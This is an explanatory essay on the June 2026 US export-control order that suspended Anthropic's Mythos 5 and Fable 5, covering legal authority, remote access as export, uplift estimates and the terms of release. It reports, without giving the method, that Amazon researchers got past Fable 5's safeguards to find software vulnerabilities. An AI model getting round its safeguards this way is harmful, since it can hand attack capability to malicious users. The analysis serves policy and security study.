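Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for organisations that use its strongest models to find and fix software flaws. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

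Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to several media reports recounted by Nolan (2026) in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*. Officials held a series of calls with Amodei.

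At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

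On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if the worry is who uses a model, because the government had approved each of these users by name. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

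### What an "is informed" letter does

Exporters normally decide for themselves whether a product needs a licence. In an "is informed" letter, BIS instead privately tells one company that specified exports now need one. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that new regulations often go through. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), officials had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

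Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. One is section 744.22 of the EAR, under which BIS can require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. Officials do not have to show that anyone has diverted the item. A company may apply for a licence, but BIS starts from a presumption of denial.

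The other is section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The text on FindLaw allows "interim controls", such as a letter to one company, but only on technology that an interagency process has identified. That process must include a public comment period, and officials must consider whether a control would limit the technology's spread abroad. On a natural reading, a letter can speed up the licensing step but cannot replace the identification process.

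### Whether using a model is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer travels. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might treat as the export:

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
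| Particular answers | Foreign users who obtain controlled technical information | The letter concerned the models, not particular answers |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

The letter relied on the last of these. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access. The bill suggests that the House did not think BIS already had this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm existing powers.

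The government's best reply is that access to a model could leak the technology itself through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from ordinary software. The EAR do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one. The comparison helps but does not settle the question, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese laboratories do it.

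Commerce could have avoided some of these problems by publishing a general control. Mayer Brown suggests using BIS's special series for unlisted products, with technical parameters that any developer could compare with its own models. That would have taken longer and required BIS to say which capability worried it.

### Why the order covered every foreigner

The military-intelligence rule names a short list of countries, but the order applied to a hospital in Britain and a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

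Officials could defend the wider scope by citing the risk of diversion. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account through a German company, and a developer usually cannot tell who is using it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that a cloud service has no stock to count and no storage site to inspect. But the order itself allowed Americans to use both models, so the officer could borrow an American's account instead. It became a complete block in practice only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American.

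A narrower order might have covered the listed countries and made Anthropic verify customers who wanted help with security work. Instead, allied governments lost a tool that some were using to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the president had just insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to cut American forces off from AI they depend on. A week later, the US government made Anthropic do much the same to US allies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that others can unplug any infrastructure they control.

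### Two readings of the same findings

David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the bypass gave access to a working cyber weapon. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to press accounts summarised by Mayer Brown, the fear was that users could access the model's full hacking ability, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

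That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and said that the bypasses Anthropic had heard about provided "no Mythos-specific uplift". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

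The government published no test results. Anthropic published its conclusions and the names of the models, but neither the Amazon report nor its own test data. It privately sent the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the report described ordinary defensive work and should never have led to an export control. She was among more than 80 security executives and experts who signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models but poor evidence about the bypass.

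Anthropic's tests show that nobody needed Fable 5 to get the results in Amazon's report, but not whether the same bypass would have worked on harder problems. Moussouris writes that the researchers used known flaws and flaws planted in new code, so the report could provide little evidence about unknown flaws in real systems.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a foreign intelligence unit has a 60 per cent chance of breaking into a certain network with the models that anyone can download. If the bypass opens up only routine defensive work, Fable 5 leaves the chance at 60 per cent and the uplift is zero. If it opens up everything Mythos 5 can do, the chance rises to 85 per cent, an uplift of 25 points. Officials who thought there was a one-in-five chance of the worse case would expect an uplift of

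0.2 × 25 = 5 percentage points

while a developer that put the chance at one in 100 would expect a quarter of a point. Both could accept every result that Anthropic published.

Testers could have narrowed the disagreement with a fairly simple test, trying the bypass on problems that Mythos 5 solves and Kimi K2.7 does not. If Fable 5 had done no better than Kimi K2.7, Anthropic's view would have been much harder to dispute. Neither side published such a test.

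*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways for a state to judge a model. The state can assess how much the model adds to what an adversary could already do (its uplift over a baseline), or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence takes the first approach. The officials also seem to have made a comparison, since one told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. But that official was comparing rival models with the whole underlying model, while Anthropic was comparing them with what the bypass had got out of Fable 5.

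Hoefer thinks the second approach is worth considering because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. This argument is weaker here, because Anthropic could switch both models off within hours. An agency with few experts may also gradually adopt the second approach without deciding to, because establishing that a model has a capability is much easier than finding out what every rival model can do.

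Officials may have had evidence beyond the Amazon report. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Days before the order, the White House had made Anthropic revoke a South Korean phone company's access over alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Proof of Chinese access would support a finding about foreign military intelligence far better than the Amazon report does. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their talks about the order.

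### The questions from Congress

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lutnick's department does not appear to have published a reply, but testimony, later letters and officials' remarks provided partial answers.

| What the members asked | What became public |
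|---|---|
| What standard did the department apply? | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, with no threshold that other developers could check |
| What technical evidence did it have? | Officials said the government made its own assessment but released none |
| Do other public models have the same capability? | An official said no other model had reached Mythos's level, without giving results |
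| Did the developer have a chance to fix the problem? | The two sides disagree |
| What would lift the order? | No criteria in advance; later letters mention safeguards and promises |

Accounts differ on how much chance Anthropic had to fix the problem. White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the deadline came at the end of those hours. Even by the officials' account, Anthropic had less than a day to investigate and fix the problem. On the evening of the order, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

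The members' question about other models has a basis in the Export Control Reform Act, which calls for a process to assess whether a comparable foreign product is available in sufficient quantity to make an American control ineffective (text on GovInfo). This is about as close as export law comes to requiring a baseline. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese and anyone can download it, so Anthropic's results, if correct, are the sort of evidence such an assessment would need.

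Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Jassy. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

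Kessler may be right about the letter without having answered the members' question, which was whether the department followed the interagency and public-comment process that section 4817 requires before it controls an emerging technology. The lack of a review also matters for the quality of the decision, because the finding was about what foreign military intelligence might do with a model, and the Defense Department and its intelligence agencies know far more about that than BIS does. Other parts of the government knew about the dispute, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined at least one of the calls with Amodei, but a call does not leave a written assessment that somebody can check.

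### Speed, expertise and reasons

The order shows that governments can act quickly. Lutnick sent his letter about a day after Jassy's warning. He could do so because the letter needed no public comment, approval from other departments or technical explanation. Undoing the order took 18 days, even though Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily at first. The government had also seen Fable 5 before its release but did not restrict it then.

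The US government had the legal power to restrict access to the models, but it depended on two companies for much of the rest of the work. Amazon found the problem, the Commerce Secretary restricted access, Anthropic built the repair, and CAISI tested it. The work was more divided than Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Writing before the dispute was over, he concluded that governments, not companies, would now decide which models are too dangerous.

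Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so on 12 June, Lutnick either overruled his own testers or did not ask them. If it reached that view later, the restriction came before the assessment. CAISI's own account would show which happened, but only Anthropic's is public.

The government did the most damage by not publishing its reasons. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, while Sacks insisted that the two disputes were unrelated. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the same administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The same letter could have come from an official with secret proof of Chinese access or one with a grudge. Lutnick could have said publicly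 which kind of capability worried him and what fix would satisfy him without exposing secrets, and told Congress the rest privately.

It is impossible to say whether the order prevented an attack, because nobody knows what foreign users would have done with Fable 5 during those 18 days. Anthropic was also not a typical developer, since it was suing the same government at the time. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers when officials asked, and Commerce did not issue an order. That could mean that cooperating helps developers avoid orders, or that officials were less worried about the model.

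### The terms of the release

The withdrawal letter of 30 June lists three promises by Anthropic: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. The letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and provides for no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a company suing over the order, but the letter's wording supports the firm's reading.

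Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Moussouris was too pessimistic in predicting that no meaningful fix was possible, but she was right that a fix would hurt defenders, because the new filter interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Government pressure therefore moved the product towards fewer misses and more false alarms, as models of joint decisions predict when either of two judges can restrict a capability.

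Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of future bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could learn the technique. The first score roughly measures uplift over a baseline, which officials and Anthropic had no shared way to discuss in June. But the scale is being written by the companies it would apply to, and it sets no score at which a government should step in.

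No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The doubts about remote access and the worldwide scope are therefore unresolved, and Commerce could rely on the same reading of the law again.

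Kessler told the House committee that he expected further rules on the release of frontier models. Until then, he said, companies know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in Executive Order 14409. That route is formally voluntary, but a developer that declines it now risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. Such letters are private, so customers may not learn of the next one until a model stops working.
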